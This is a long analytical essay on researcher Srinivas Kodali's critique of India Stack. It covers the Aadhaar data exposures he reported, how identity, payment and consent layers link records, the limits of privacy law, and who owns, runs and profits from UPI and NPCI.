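# Srinivas Kodali's critique of India Stack and the export of digital public infrastructure

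## Who Srinivas Kodali is and what India Stack does

India Stack is a set of linked digital systems for identity, payments, documents and data sharing. Government departments and private companies connect their software to it through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. The Indian government promotes the same model to other countries as digital public infrastructure (DPI). Srinivas Kodali, an Indian researcher on digitisation, argues that these systems extend the state's control over people and serve private interests.

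Kodali works with the Free Software Movement of India and writes for the news sites The Wire and Scroll.in. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, interviewed Kodali in 2022 and described Kodali as a "hacktivist" who researches digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, surveillance and privacy. Much of Kodali's writing is polemical, but Kodali's reputation rests partly on a series of more easily checked reports about personal data that government websites had left exposed.

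### Government data in the open

The best-known of these reports concerns Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number. Sinha and Kodali (2017), in *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)*, documented four government projects whose websites showed Aadhaar numbers alongside people's financial details. They put the total at 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *130 Million Aadhaar Numbers Were Made Public, Says New Report*. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, denied any breach, according to Firstpost's *Aadhaar numbers of 135 mn Indians may have leaked, claims CIS report*. Both statements can be true, because Sinha and Kodali were describing departments that published the numbers on their own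 web pages, which can happen without anyone breaking into UIDAI's central database.

A similar leak occurred a year later in Andhra Pradesh, a southern state whose rural job scheme had already featured in the 2017 report. The scheme is part of a national programme that guarantees paid work to rural households. On 26 April 2018, Kodali emailed a warning about the state's Benefit Disbursement Portal, a website for the scheme's wages and for social security pensions. Anyone could open the portal and see the names, villages, job card numbers and Aadhaar numbers of 8,938,138 people. The Hindu put the scheme's beneficiaries at 10.2 million, so the list covered nearly nine in ten of them.

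The state masked the Aadhaar numbers within hours, though Kodali had received no reply from officials. Senior staff in the state's IT department did not know that the numbers had been on the portal. The department's principal secretary, K. Vijayanand, said the state had just opened a cyber security centre, which needed another week to stabilise. Shortly before, Kodali had revealed a separate leak on the website of the state's Housing Corporation. Officials had removed housing beneficiaries' Aadhaar numbers from that website, but the bank account and ration card numbers, caste and other details of more than 4.49 million people were still there when The Hindu went to press.

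APOnline, a joint venture between the state government and the software company Tata Consultancy Services, maintained the Benefit Disbursement Portal, according to Scroll.in's *Andhra Pradesh government uploaded online Aadhaar data of 89 lakh MGNREGS workers* (2018). Kodali objected to calling the episode a hack: "it is the government itself putting out data that it shouldn't be making public". Two days earlier, Kodali had reported a different department of the same state for publishing the Aadhaar data of more than 134,000 people along with their caste and religion. Kodali wrote in a post reproduced by The News Minute (2018) that nobody would be held accountable for that either, because a state law passed after the 2017 exposures freed officials from responsibility for the data's security.

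These cases show that once many offices collect the same number, its protection depends on the most careless of them, whatever UIDAI does with its own servers. They do not show how much harm followed. Kodali told The Hindu that political parties and businesses could misuse the list, which is plausible, but the newspaper reported no case of anyone doing so.

Kodali also wanted a safe way to report such flaws. In March 2018, a month before the Andhra Pradesh disclosure, Kodali wrote in Scroll.in that UIDAI's chief executive had promised researchers a legal reporting channel the previous year, but none had appeared. People who raised problems in public had faced criminal complaints. Two national bodies in India took reports of security flaws, but Kodali thought that UIDAI had to respond first because it held the data, and that a call centre and private messages on Twitter were no substitute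 for a secure channel.

UIDAI moved slowly. Its *Bug Bounty Circular*, dated July 2022, set out a plan to let 20 vetted researchers look for flaws if they held an Aadhaar number and signed a non-disclosure agreement. UIDAI (2026) announced its first structured programme of this kind in March 2026, again with 20 researchers, and with rewards based on the severity of the flaw. The announcement lists UIDAI's website, its myAadhaar portal and its QR code application as the systems to examine. It does not include state welfare portals like the one in Andhra Pradesh, so the programme only partly meets Kodali's request.

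### What happens when someone opens a bank account

Kodali's complaints start with Aadhaar because so much else depends on it. *Stack is the New Black* (Parsheera, 2024) describes the four layers in India Stack's original design: "presenceless" (identity), "paperless" (documents), "cashless" (payments) and "consent" (data sharing). A shopkeeper who opens a bank account from her phone may use all four.

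She first gives the bank her Aadhaar number. The bank, which needs UIDAI's authorisation to use its API, sends the number to UIDAI with a fingerprint or other proof that the number is hers. UIDAI compares this with the record it made when she enrolled. If they match, UIDAI uses a function called eKYC (electronic "know your customer") to send the bank her personal details, including her photograph. The bank can treat this reply as proof of identity and address. In his Scroll.in essay, Kodali singled out this step because it gives sensitive information to a third party.

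She then signs the application with eSign, an electronic signature service that confirms her identity using her Aadhaar credentials. If the bank also asks for a driving licence, she can get it from DigiLocker, an electronic document wallet that belongs to a division of the IT ministry. The transport department supplies the licence in electronic form. By early 2023, more than 2,000 issuers, including insurers and universities, had joined DigiLocker.

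Once the account is open, she links it to a payment app and pays a supplier. The app sends her instruction to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts through competing apps. The money then moves from her bank to the supplier's. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company owned by banks and payment firms, runs UPI.

The fourth layer is used when she applies to another lender for a loan and the lender wants to see her account history. Under the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the request goes through an intermediary called a consent manager. The request specifies which records the lender wants, how long the lender may keep them and who will process them. She can approve it and later withdraw her approval. Tiwari, Packer and Matthan (2023) explain in *Data by People, for People* that, as a safeguard,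 the consent manager can see who the parties are but cannot read the records, and the bank that releases the records does not learn who asked for them or why. The customer pays about seven US cents for each request.

A government agency answers the first request, a ministry's document wallet the second, an industry-owned company the third, and a bank, through an intermediary, the fourth. No single body operates India Stack, so anyone who alleges central control has to explain how it arises among such different owners. Kodali's explanation is the shared Aadhaar number. He told Frontline that Aadhaar "is the foundation for Digital India", the government's digitisation programme.

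### From Aadhaar to "digital public infrastructure"

The government set up UIDAI in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, the billionaire co-founder of the software company Infosys, to cut corruption and waste in welfare. Enrolment was officially voluntary, but Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025), a history of the model, reports that welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to claim benefits and that the billionth person enrolled in 2016. UIDAI had already redesigned Aadhaar in 2013, after consulting the banking industry, so that outside companies could use it to check identity and residence.

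The same year, a group of software entrepreneurs founded iSPIRT, the Indian Software Product Industry Roundtable. They wanted to sell products to Indians instead of services to Western companies, so they needed Indian customers they could reach online. In 2013 only about one Indian in eight was online. Several people from outside government had helped build Aadhaar, and Parsheera notes that many of them were, or later became, iSPIRT volunteers. In May 2015 the government ordered its digital projects to publish open APIs. iSPIRT packaged the resulting APIs as "IndiaStack" and promoted them to start-ups, adding UPI after it launched in 2016.

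iSPIRT owns none of these systems. Over time it also lost its hold on the brand, which the government now claims as its own and, in Parsheera's account, seldom credits to iSPIRT. A government portal that opened in 2022 to show India Stack to the world included the Covid vaccination platform CoWin and a contact-tracing app, neither of which belonged to the original four layers.

The systems are called India Stack in India and digital public infrastructure when India exports them, as a speaker explains in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Bangalore Ideology*. Critics object to the word "public". Unlike the brand name "India Stack", which implies nothing about ownership, the term "public infrastructure" likens the software to roads and ports, over which people expect to have some say. The Observer Research Foundation's *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* explicitly compares the software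 to roads and ports.

IT for Change's *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) objects, as its title suggests, that the strategy has lost its public character. According to a writer for Bot Populi, the state provides a gateway of open APIs, on which public bodies and private firms build the services that people use. Phenomenal World traces a similar change in how iSPIRT used the term "public goods". In 2013 it meant things like Linux, the operating system that volunteers built and gave away. Later it meant platforms that the state and the software industry had built together, and that Indians often had little choice about using.

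Defenders can fairly answer that "public" also means open to anyone, as a public market is, and UPI is reasonably public in that sense. The word describes UPI's ownership and accountability much less well, and a foreign government that hears "public" may well assume the system is publicly owned and accountable to the public.

### The case for the model and its figures

Tiwari and colleagues, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, make one of the best cases for India Stack. They suggest that a digital economy left to itself drifts toward either heavy state control or an unregulated market. India, they argue, found a middle course in which public bodies design the common systems and set the rules, and private firms compete to serve customers. No company has to build its own identity check or payment network, so serving a poor customer costs less. Because the apps all connect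 to the same system, people can pay each other even if they use different apps, and they get the benefits of a huge network without a monopolist charging for them.

Their evidence is mostly about how many people the system reaches. In 2008, only one Indian in eight had a verifiable identity. After Aadhaar began, the share of adults with bank accounts rose from a quarter to over 80 percent within a decade. By one estimate, this would otherwise have taken nearly 50 years.

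The rise in accounts was real and very large, but the 50-year estimate is much less certain. Tiwari and colleagues call it rough, and it compares what happened with a guess about what would have happened if India had taken the traditional path. It also doesn't show how much of the rise was due to Aadhaar, because from 2014 the government was running a separate national drive to open basic accounts for people who had none.

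M. S. Sriram, a scholar who advised India's central bank on financial inclusion, argued in 2014 that the meaning of "financial inclusion" had narrowed. It had once covered savings, credit and current accounts together. By the time Aadhaar's promoters took up the term, Phenomenal World reports in summarising Sriram, it had come to mean identity checks and digital payments, which made Aadhaar look indispensable and left aside harder problems of banking for the poor. On that view, the 80 percent figure counts people who have bank accounts but doesn't measure what those accounts are worth to them. Similarly, the 1.1 billion accounts that Tiwari and colleagues mention in connection with DEPA are accounts whose holders could share their data, and the figure doesn't show how many did so and got a loan.

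Claims that Aadhaar saves money are even weaker. UIDAI's chief said in 2021 that it had saved the state 2.25 trillion rupees. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera had argued in 2018 that the government's savings figures had no solid basis, one of several challenges Parsheera cites. Phenomenal World found no source for the widely repeated figures on how much Aadhaar reduced a bank's cost of signing up a customer.

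Making an identity check a condition of staying on a register can also reduce the number of people a scheme reaches. The Andhra Pradesh job scheme, whose workers' numbers Kodali found online in 2018, is a recent example. In October 2025, LibTech India's *Guarantee Under Strain* warned that an Aadhaar eKYC requirement put nearly 3.8 million registered workers in the state at risk. Over the six weeks of the eKYC drive that autumn, the register shrank from 12.47 million workers to 11.05 million, according to The Hans India's *14.2 lakh MGNREGA workers dropped during e-KYC drive*. The timing suggests that the drive caused the drop, but it is unclear how many of the 1.42 million still had a right to work under the scheme, because any clean-up of a register also removes duplicates and people who have died.

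### Four claims

Kodali and other critics of India Stack make four main claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Centralisation: a common identity number places control over people's identity, data and transactions in one body or one common system. Kodali makes this claim most directly, and has made it for years.
2. Private capture: private firms have gained control of, or most of the profit from, "public rails" (shared systems that the state promotes or funds and on which private services run) without matching public accountability. Parsheera and Phenomenal World supply much of the detail here.
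3. Promotion abroad: India offers other countries a proven model while its results at home are still in dispute. Kodali comes near this in The Wire's *Digital India Has Run Out of Freedoms* (2023), a column about a state intent on "building India as an economic model" and selling digitisation to its own citizens as a success story.
4. Artificial intelligence: AI services built on these identity and data systems will inherit their faults and spread them further.

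## How a common identity number can centralise control

Kodali supports the first claim by contrasting Digital India with the early internet. In his 2023 column for The Wire, he writes that the early internet's builders valued anonymity and tried to keep governments and corporations away from it. He takes this ideal from John Perry Barlow, an American campaigner whose 1996 manifesto declared that governments had no sovereignty over cyberspace. Kodali argues that Digital India has the opposite foundation because it starts from an identity number. He had drawn the same contrast in 2022, when he told Frontline that India pushed ahead with Aadhaar in 2009 after the terrorist attacks on Mumbai. He linked the National Population Register, which came up at the same time, to national security.

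This history is a little romanticised, since many early users reached the internet through universities and employers that knew who they were. Anonymity would not suit a ration shop, which has to know whether a customer has already collected this month's rice. But the shop could identify her by a ration card number that no other office uses. Kodali's more serious objection is to using one number everywhere.

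Kodali told Frontline that Aadhaar began with subsidies and then spread to payments, health, data and voter identity cards. He said the government meant to track each person from birth to death. Officials called the idea "predictive governance". For example, a citizen would receive a voter card on turning 18 without asking for one. Kodali thought that a government with such a profile of everyone would make dissent very difficult.

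In a 2024 talk in Hyderabad reported by The Hindu, Kodali called policing built on Aadhaar "a controlling system". He said the same of DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition to let passengers through airport checkpoints, because whoever runs the gate decides who may pass. DigiYatra fits that description only if travellers lose the option of showing paper documents.

### How three registers become one profile

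An invented example helps explain how control arises when so many different bodies run the systems. Suppose a district keeps three registers, and the name Lakshmi Devi appears in each, in one spelling or another.

| Register | Name and address | Other details | Common number, added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rations | Lakshmi Devi, House 12 | Family of five, 25 kg of rice a month | 4417 |
| Electricity | L. Devi, Temple Road | 90 units a month | 4417 |
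| Vehicles | Laxmi Devi, Rampur | One car | 4417 |

Without the last column, an official who wants to know whether the ration customer owns a car has to guess from her name. If forty women in the district share that name, most guesses will be wrong, and someone has to visit the house to check.

Now each office asks its customers for their common number and adds it to their records, a step that Indian officials call "seeding". A short program can then find every row with the number 4417 and produce a profile of a family of five that uses little electricity and owns a car. The three registers stay where they were, each under a different owner.

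The state then decides that car owners are not eligible for subsidised rice, and the program cancels the ration card. The car may belong to a different Laxmi Devi because a clerk copied 4417 from the wrong form, but the first one still loses her rice and has to prove the mistake. Whoever can query all three registers and set the rule has central control, even without owning any of the data.

The Reporters' Collective's *Documents Show Modi Govt Building 360 Degree Database To Track Every Indian* (2020) gives a real example of two lists that officials could join in this way, one of income tax numbers and the other of mobile phone numbers. The police may not need a joined database. Officers who know a suspect's Aadhaar number can ask a bank for everything it holds under that number without going to UIDAI, as The Wire's *Fingerprints, Aadhaar and Law Enforcement* explains.

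Kodali anticipated the objection that India has no single master database, arguing in an earlier column for The Wire that this makes no difference if government systems can exchange everything they hold. He is right about how databases work, but he exaggerated when he wrote that "every database out there is now interconnected" and that the plan to link them was complete. He gave Frontline a more modest figure, saying that Aadhaar linked at least 80 government databases, but he did not list them.

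Governments can profile people without Aadhaar. In October 2018 the southern state of Telangana offered the central government a profiling system that did not rely on it, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). A government can also match people's records by name, address and phone number, though this takes more work and produces more mistakes. A common number makes profiling much easier, but abolishing Aadhaar would not end it.

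### What the design prevents

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who helped the government prepare its data protection law, gives the fullest defence of the design. He also co-wrote the International Monetary Fund article that praised India's middle course. In *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, Iyer (2023) asked him about surveillance, leaks and people who lose their rations.

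Matthan's main point is that Aadhaar's designers rejected search, because anyone who searches a database for one person also comes across others. Aadhaar authentication instead returns a yes or no to a narrow question, such as whether a number belongs to a name. Companies and departments cannot search the database because the layer they build on does not offer search.

He adds that UIDAI's database is the only central store in India's DPI. Banks keep their own financial records and hospitals their own medical ones, so a thief who breaks into one hospital's records does not get another's. When financial records are shared, it is with the customer's consent, as in the shopkeeper's loan application.

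These are real protections, and a searchable national database would be much worse. But Aadhaar can return more than a "yes or no". When the shopkeeper's bank used eKYC, it received her personal details and photograph.

A larger difficulty is that the joining in the three-register example happens outside UIDAI. Even if UIDAI's database were perfectly secure and disclosed nothing, the district could still match its own rows. Kodali made this argument in *The Threat Of Aadhaar-Enabled Surveillance* (2018). He accepted that the central database holds fewer than ten details about each person, but he was worried about the State Resident Data Hubs, databases that state governments had built with UIDAI's support.

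States helped to enrol people in Aadhaar, and some also used the enrolment software to collect people's caste, religion, occupation and bank details. They then used the Aadhaar number to link these details with records from other departments in data hubs. Kodali listed 13 states, including Delhi, that had at least partly built such hubs. He said the hubs began as a way to remove fake welfare claimants and later spread to policing, tax and health.

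In July 2017 UIDAI told the Supreme Court that its design "precludes even the possibility of profiling individuals". That is defensible as a statement about UIDAI's own servers, but UIDAI also denied that a single identifier would let other government agencies profile people. By then it already belonged to a committee planning something very similar.

Kodali and a reporter obtained that committee's papers under India's Right to Information Act. The papers describe a National Social Registry that would use Aadhaar to combine data on every citizen's religion, caste, income, property and family ties. It would update automatically when someone moved to another city, changed jobs, bought property or married. The rural development ministry wanted the registry to keep welfare lists current, which is a sensible aim. But Himanshu, an economist who had served on an earlier committee, told the reporter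 that his colleagues had recommended a register of eligible families, not a profile of the whole population.

The ministry also proposed to get round the consent requirement by treating anyone who agreed to share data with one agency as having agreed to share it with all of them. The papers record only a plan, and officials were still preparing a pilot in March 2020, but they show that officials understood what a common number could do.

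Matthan nearly concedes the point. He told Iyer that the systems could certainly be connected, and that whether the government allows it is a separate, regulatory question. Shortly after Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act, Abraham (2016) argued in *Surveillance Project* that a system's architecture does much to decide whether it serves governance or surveillance. Matthan also wants democratic values built into the technology, but the two disagree about whether Aadhaar achieves this. On joining state registers, Abraham has the better case, because the design offers very little protection there and the law has to provide it.

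### What the law forbids

The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar in September 2018. According to *Digitalisation, AI and Society* (2024), a discussion paper from Ashoka University, the majority restricted it to welfare, while a minority judgment found the whole scheme unconstitutional. The majority did, however, let the government keep linking the number to income tax.

Defenders of Aadhaar can fairly say that India's Supreme Court considered the surveillance argument and let the programme continue. Anupam Saraph, one of the petitioners, told The Reporters' Collective that the judges had examined what UIDAI could do with Aadhaar but ignored what the rest of the government could do. Kodali also thought the court had not fully addressed the joined databases. If they are right, the judgment does little to settle whether a state may build such databases.

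In an earlier ruling, in 2017, the same court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and set conditions for any state action that limits it. The action must have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, be rationally connected to that purpose, and be necessary and proportionate. Prasanna S., a lawyer who argued in the Aadhaar case, said that the registry's blanket consent would go against the court's directions. In his reading, a legitimate purpose must be single and definite, and a general consent to data sharing does not name such a purpose.

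The Aadhaar Act has its own protections. Carnegie Endowment (2017) pointed to section 28, which makes UIDAI responsible for the security of people's identity information. When The Reporters' Collective published the papers in 2020, Aadhaar's regulations also barred an organisation from reusing information from an Aadhaar check for another purpose. Officials on the registry committee complained that such rules would make their database very difficult to build, which is fairly good evidence that the rules mattered. UIDAI told them that amendments were coming.

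#### Private companies

The government has again allowed much of the private use that the 2018 judgment barred. Kodali noted in The Wire that the court had prohibited sharing this data with the private sector. In January 2025, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) extended Aadhaar authentication to private companies, for services including online shopping, travel, hospitality and health. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, companies need approval and may use authentication only for purposes listed in the rules. Those purposes are broad and include "ease of living".

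A second route opened in December 2025, when new regulations let organisations register with UIDAI to verify people's identity through the Aadhaar app, a process called offline verification. In a circular, the Delhi government's Information Technology Department (2026) suggests using it for hotel and guest house registration, and says private companies have already signed up. Each of these checks may be harmless, but together they give many more businesses a reason to ask for Aadhaar.

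#### The data protection act

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. That month, Kodali called the act "full of exceptions that suppress our freedoms". He had told Frontline a year earlier that any such law would keep exceptions for national security and protect people from fraud and commercial exploitation more than from the state.

Kodali was largely right about the exceptions in India's privacy law, which Anandan (2026) sets out in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*. The state needs no consent to process personal data for subsidies, benefits and services, or for any function under any law. Some law enforcement work is exempt from the act's core duties, and the government can exempt whole agencies by notice. For five years it can also switch off any provision. European law allows exceptions too, but requires them to be necessary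 and proportionate.

Rule 5 of the *DPDP Rules 2025* requires public bodies to meet set standards when they use personal data to provide benefits, licences or permits. But Storyboard18's *Govt notifies final DPDP Rules* reported that the rule starts only 18 months after publication. The act takes full effect on 13 May 2027.

The right to privacy comes from the constitution, so it still applies despite the exceptions, but because of them someone with a complaint against an exempt agency has to rely on the courts, which are slow and expensive. The Supreme Court is already hearing challenges to the act. In October 2026 it asked the government to respond to another challenge, over press freedom, and listed it for 17 November with the pending cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

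### What happens in practice

Delhi is building a real version of the three registers. Its data hub will take records from the city's food, revenue, water, power and tax departments and its municipal corporation. An official quoted by ThePrint said it would hold people's income, caste, occupation, education and family size, so that staff could cross-check welfare applications. The hub should open in April 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Unified data hub to streamline welfare delivery to launch in April 2027* (2026). If both dates hold, it will open a few weeks before the data protection act takes full effect.

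The official terms are better than Kodali's account suggests. According to Business Standard's *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026), Aadhaar checks on the platform are voluntary. Staff must ask for consent and tell people that they can use a passport, voter card or other photo identity instead. The government must not deny a service to anyone who refuses an Aadhaar check or cannot complete one.

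Other Delhi rules make that choice much less free. The city's lieutenant governor has approved a plan to make Aadhaar mandatory for income certificates, which Outlook Money says people need for old-age pensions, widows' pensions and some student fee refunds. The government has also told departments to attach an Aadhaar number to every welfare beneficiary's record, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026). The same order requires them to encrypt the numbers, which is a sensible response to leaks like those Kodali exposed, but departments that use the shared vault cannot delete a number from it. A resident can therefore refuse an Aadhaar check on the new platform and still have their Aadhaar number in the records behind it.

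The hub has not yet opened and nobody has lost a benefit because of it, so it is evidence only that such control is possible. The Pioneer's report shows that seeding in Delhi was still incomplete in August 2026, years after Kodali had called the linking of India's databases complete.

The evidence that the state makes services conditional on Aadhaar is firmer. Burt (2026) reported in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that from 1 October 2026 households needed an Aadhaar biometric check to refill a subsidised cooking-gas cylinder. In 2017 the economist Reetika Khera met Kapil Paikra, a man in the central state of Chhattisgarh who had been bedridden since a road accident in 2009. Khera (2019) wrote that officials had stopped his food rations because he had not given them an Aadhaar number. He could not get to an enrolment centre, and his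 wife asked whether she should carry his bed there.

Matthan replies that most such cases came from Aadhaar's early years, and that people whose fingerprints fail can use a phone code or a QR code. These alternatives would help many people, but not someone in Paikra's position, who has no number to verify. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reported that under new central government identity rules from October 2026, benefits should continue for people without Aadhaar. It is too early to tell whether local offices will follow the rules.

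Private companies have misused the number as well. In 2018, Kodali described how the telecoms company Airtel had opened bank accounts, without customers' knowledge, for those who linked their phones to Aadhaar. About 2 billion rupees of their government subsidies then went into those accounts. The government also used Aadhaar to determine where to send the subsidies, so the money could be redirected without anyone building a profile of the customers.

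The evidence for political control is weaker. Kodali told Frontline that Telangana had shared the results of a 2014 household survey with the police, and he said in Hyderabad that officials later used profiles built from it to cancel ration cards and remove voters from the rolls. The Reporters' Collective reported that algorithms may have deprived millions of people of their vote in Telangana and Rajasthan in 2018. Wrongly removing voters is a serious harm even when accidental, but it is different from targeting opponents. Kodali also said in the Influence Industry Project's *Government data in political hands* that profiling helps a state government choose which schemes to announce before an election. That would give the ruling party an unfair advantage, though district totals might work nearly as well as personal records.

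Kodali's prediction about dissent goes well beyond these cases. In his 2023 column he complained that the police had arrested activists and journalists on flimsy grounds, but he did not connect the arrests to Aadhaar. He also did not name anyone, in the column, the interview or his 2018 essay, whose joined profile officials had used to punish them for their politics.

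## Who owns, runs and profits from UPI

Kodali's chapter in *Conversations on Data Justice in India* (Manzar, Sulfath and RA, 2023) discusses how the government and private companies control data about Indians. His main complaint is that the government treats people's data as its own property. He says citizens cannot inspect what UIDAI holds about them or learn how it uses the data. The editors built the book from interviews and panel discussions, and Kodali argues more from examples than from measurements.

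Kodali's example from the private sector is credit scoring. CIBIL, a credit bureau, collects lending records from banks, and anyone can ask it for their own score. Some fintech companies build scores from data taken from people's phones without consent. Their borrowers cannot see the data or the algorithm that sets their interest rate. CIBIL is also a private company, so Kodali is objecting here more to secrecy than to private ownership.

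Kodali wants communities to collect and control their own data, as a Maori data trust in New Zealand does. He admits that Indian communities would need money and technical help. It is also hard to see how this would work for payments, because the payer and the payee may belong to different communities and both have a claim to the record.

The chapter does not mention UPI or NPCI. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the government's digital services, discusses UPI in the same book and compares the data from such systems to crude oil, which becomes more valuable after processing. Singh wants the government to remove personal details first. Other critics have made the detailed case about UPI, which depends on what happens when someone pays.

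### The path of an 800-rupee payment

Suppose a customer buys 800 rupees' worth of groceries and pays with PhonePe, the most popular UPI app.

1. The customer scans the shop's QR code, which contains the shop's UPI address, and enters the amount and a PIN.
2. PhonePe is not a bank, so it sends the instruction through a sponsoring bank to NPCI's switch, the central system that passes messages between banks.
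3. The switch asks the customer's bank for the money. The bank checks the PIN and the balance, and takes 800 rupees from the account.
4. The switch tells the shopkeeper's bank to add 800 rupees to her account, and both sides get a confirmation.

PhonePe never holds the money, but it sees the transaction. *One switch, many businesses* (Goswami, 2026) describes this as a deliberate split, in which the bank keeps the account and the app collects the customer's approval. Each bank and NPCI also have a record of the payment. Scroll.in reported complaints from people who received messages from an HDFC Bank service for merchants after paying through UPI. One concluded that either the app or the bank had passed on his phone number.

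Neither the customer nor the shopkeeper pays for the transfer. According to Goswami, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, estimated in 2022 that processing an 800-rupee merchant payment cost about two rupees. The two banks, the app and NPCI share that cost, and taxpayers cover part of it. Reddy and Byadwal (2026) report in *To Whom is NPCI Accountable* that the government allocated 87.3 billion rupees between 2021 and 2025 to make up for the missing fees on small UPI payments and on RuPay, NPCI's card network. For 2024–25, the government set aside 15 billion rupees for small UPI payments, less than half of the previous year's amount, according to *Cash vs digital*.

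PhonePe and its rivals accept this because free payments bring them customers they can sell loans, insurance and investments to. They also get the transaction data almost free. Goswami cites research by Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, who found that firms using cashless payments were more likely to get a loan, paid less interest and could borrow more. So the shopkeeper may also gain from her payment history. Kodali's complaint about credit scores would still apply if she could not see how a lender had used that history.

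#### The planned merchant fee

The apps and banks may soon earn money from the payments themselves. In September 2026 a UPI steering committee set the merchant discount rate (MDR), a fee that merchants pay, at 0.4 percent on most merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, capped at 300 rupees. Under the planned split reported in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026), a merchant would pay 20 rupees on a sale of 5,000 rupees, of which the customer's bank would get 8, payment gateways 6, the app 4 and the app's sponsoring bank 2.

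Banks would therefore take at least half of the fee. State-owned banks lead on the paying side of UPI and private banks on the receiving side, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), so much of the largest share would go to state-owned banks. This weakens the idea that the apps would take most of the direct income from UPI. The fee would apply to only about 4 percent of merchant transactions, but in *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026), Business Standard still expected it to raise the apps' earnings.

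Goswami had warned in August that a percentage fee would drive small payments back to cash, because 0.3 percent of a 40-rupee purchase is far less than the cost of processing it. The committee's 2,000-rupee threshold largely avoids that problem. If a larger payment also costs about two rupees to process, the fee on a 5,000-rupee sale would cover the cost of processing that sale and nine small ones.

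The fee was due to start on 15 October. Opposition politicians called it a tax, and the committee postponed it until after Diwali, which fell in early November. Merchants were still not paying it at the end of November.

### One switch for every payment

Critics of UPI often combine three complaints that need separate evidence: that everything depends on NPCI's switch, that NPCI is a private body and escapes public scrutiny, and that two apps dominate.

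Payments from every UPI app pass through the switch, so if it breaks down, no app works, whereas if PhonePe breaks down, customers can open another app. A series of outages disrupted UPI in 2025. Because they were brief, they are better evidence of how exposed people are to a failure than of lasting harm.

A long UPI outage would mostly disrupt everyday purchases, such as lunch. UPI carried 86.7 percent of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6 percent by value, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Most of the value moves through a separate system for large transfers, so most large business payments could continue.

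A central switch also makes good technical sense. Goswami counts 703 banks and other participants in UPI. Connecting every pair directly would take 246,753 links, whereas a hub needs 703. India could have more than one hub, and in 2020 the RBI invited companies to propose rivals to NPCI. Six consortia applied, with members including Amazon, Google, Facebook and the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Tata. The RBI issued no licences and had dropped the scheme by 2023, saying the proposals offered substitutes for what already existed.

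Goswami takes this as evidence that a second switch makes no commercial sense, and writes that every applicant walked away. But by his own account the regulator closed the scheme, so nobody found out whether a rival could have survived. Reddy and Byadwal think there is room for competitors and blame the RBI for failing to admit any. Goswami is more persuasive on cost, because a second switch would have to reach the same bank accounts as the first and would split the traffic that pays for both. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, also has a single switch, but the central bank runs it, so a country with one switch can still choose who is accountable for it.

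### Who NPCI answers to

NPCI is less private than critics sometimes suggest. Ten banks founded it with equal stakes, and it had 56 member banks by 2016. In 2020 it admitted payment companies and other new kinds of firm, according to NPCI's *Sustainability Report* (2024). Reddy and Byadwal say that it now has 65 shareholders and that state-owned banks have always held the majority. NPCI is also a non-profit company, so its shareholders cannot take dividends.

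In an essay for CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre that studies India, Parsheera counts NPCI among "private companies with a public purpose". She thinks this form has the advantages of restraining shareholders who might want to profit at users' expense and letting the company hire and buy more flexibly than a government department could. She also thinks it creates problems of competition and governance.

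The main governance problem is that NPCI denies that it is legally a public body. It has argued that it is not a "public authority" under the Right to Information Act, which Kodali and a reporter used to obtain the papers on the National Social Registry. It has also argued that it is not "the state" under Article 12 of the constitution. If courts accept that second argument, people cannot enforce their fundamental rights against NPCI as they could against a ministry.

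The Quint reported that NPCI's managing director, Dilip Asbe, argued the company's case in person in October 2019 at the Central Information Commission, which rules on disputes under the information law. The commission agreed with NPCI that December, finding that the government did not have "pervasive control" of the company because it owned no shares directly, appointed no directors and did not run it day to day. The commission treated the state-owned banks as separate from the government that owns them.

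Reddy and Byadwal call the ruling poorly reasoned. They point out that NPCI counts as a government company under company law, which is why the national auditor appoints its auditor. When Parliament debated the payments law, P. Chidambaram, then finance minister, promised that NPCI would be "a public sector corporation owned by the public sector banks". Reddy and Byadwal also argue that public money sustains NPCI. That argument is weaker than the others, since the government described the 87.3 billion rupees as support for participants in the payment system, including banks and apps.

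The dispute over the merchant fee is newer evidence of government control. In September 2026 about 20 trade leaders took their objections to the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. Two weeks later the steering committee postponed the fee, and the traders' confederation thanked the government. This does not prove that Sitharaman ordered the postponement, but the traders clearly thought she could influence the decision.

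NPCI's admirers also describe it as a public institution. Jiang and Belli (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty and Payments*, present UPI as a way for the Indian state to assert its sovereignty and say that the RBI governs NPCI. A paper from IIM Bangalore, a business school, praises the non-profit form because it prevents both bailouts and monopoly profits. The RBI's supervision is a real check on NPCI, but it gives customers no right to see the records when they want to know why payments failed. Reddy and Byadwal have the better case on accountability, because a company owned by public-sector banks, and whose prices ministers discuss, should not be exempt from a law meant for public bodies.

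### Two apps and a delayed cap

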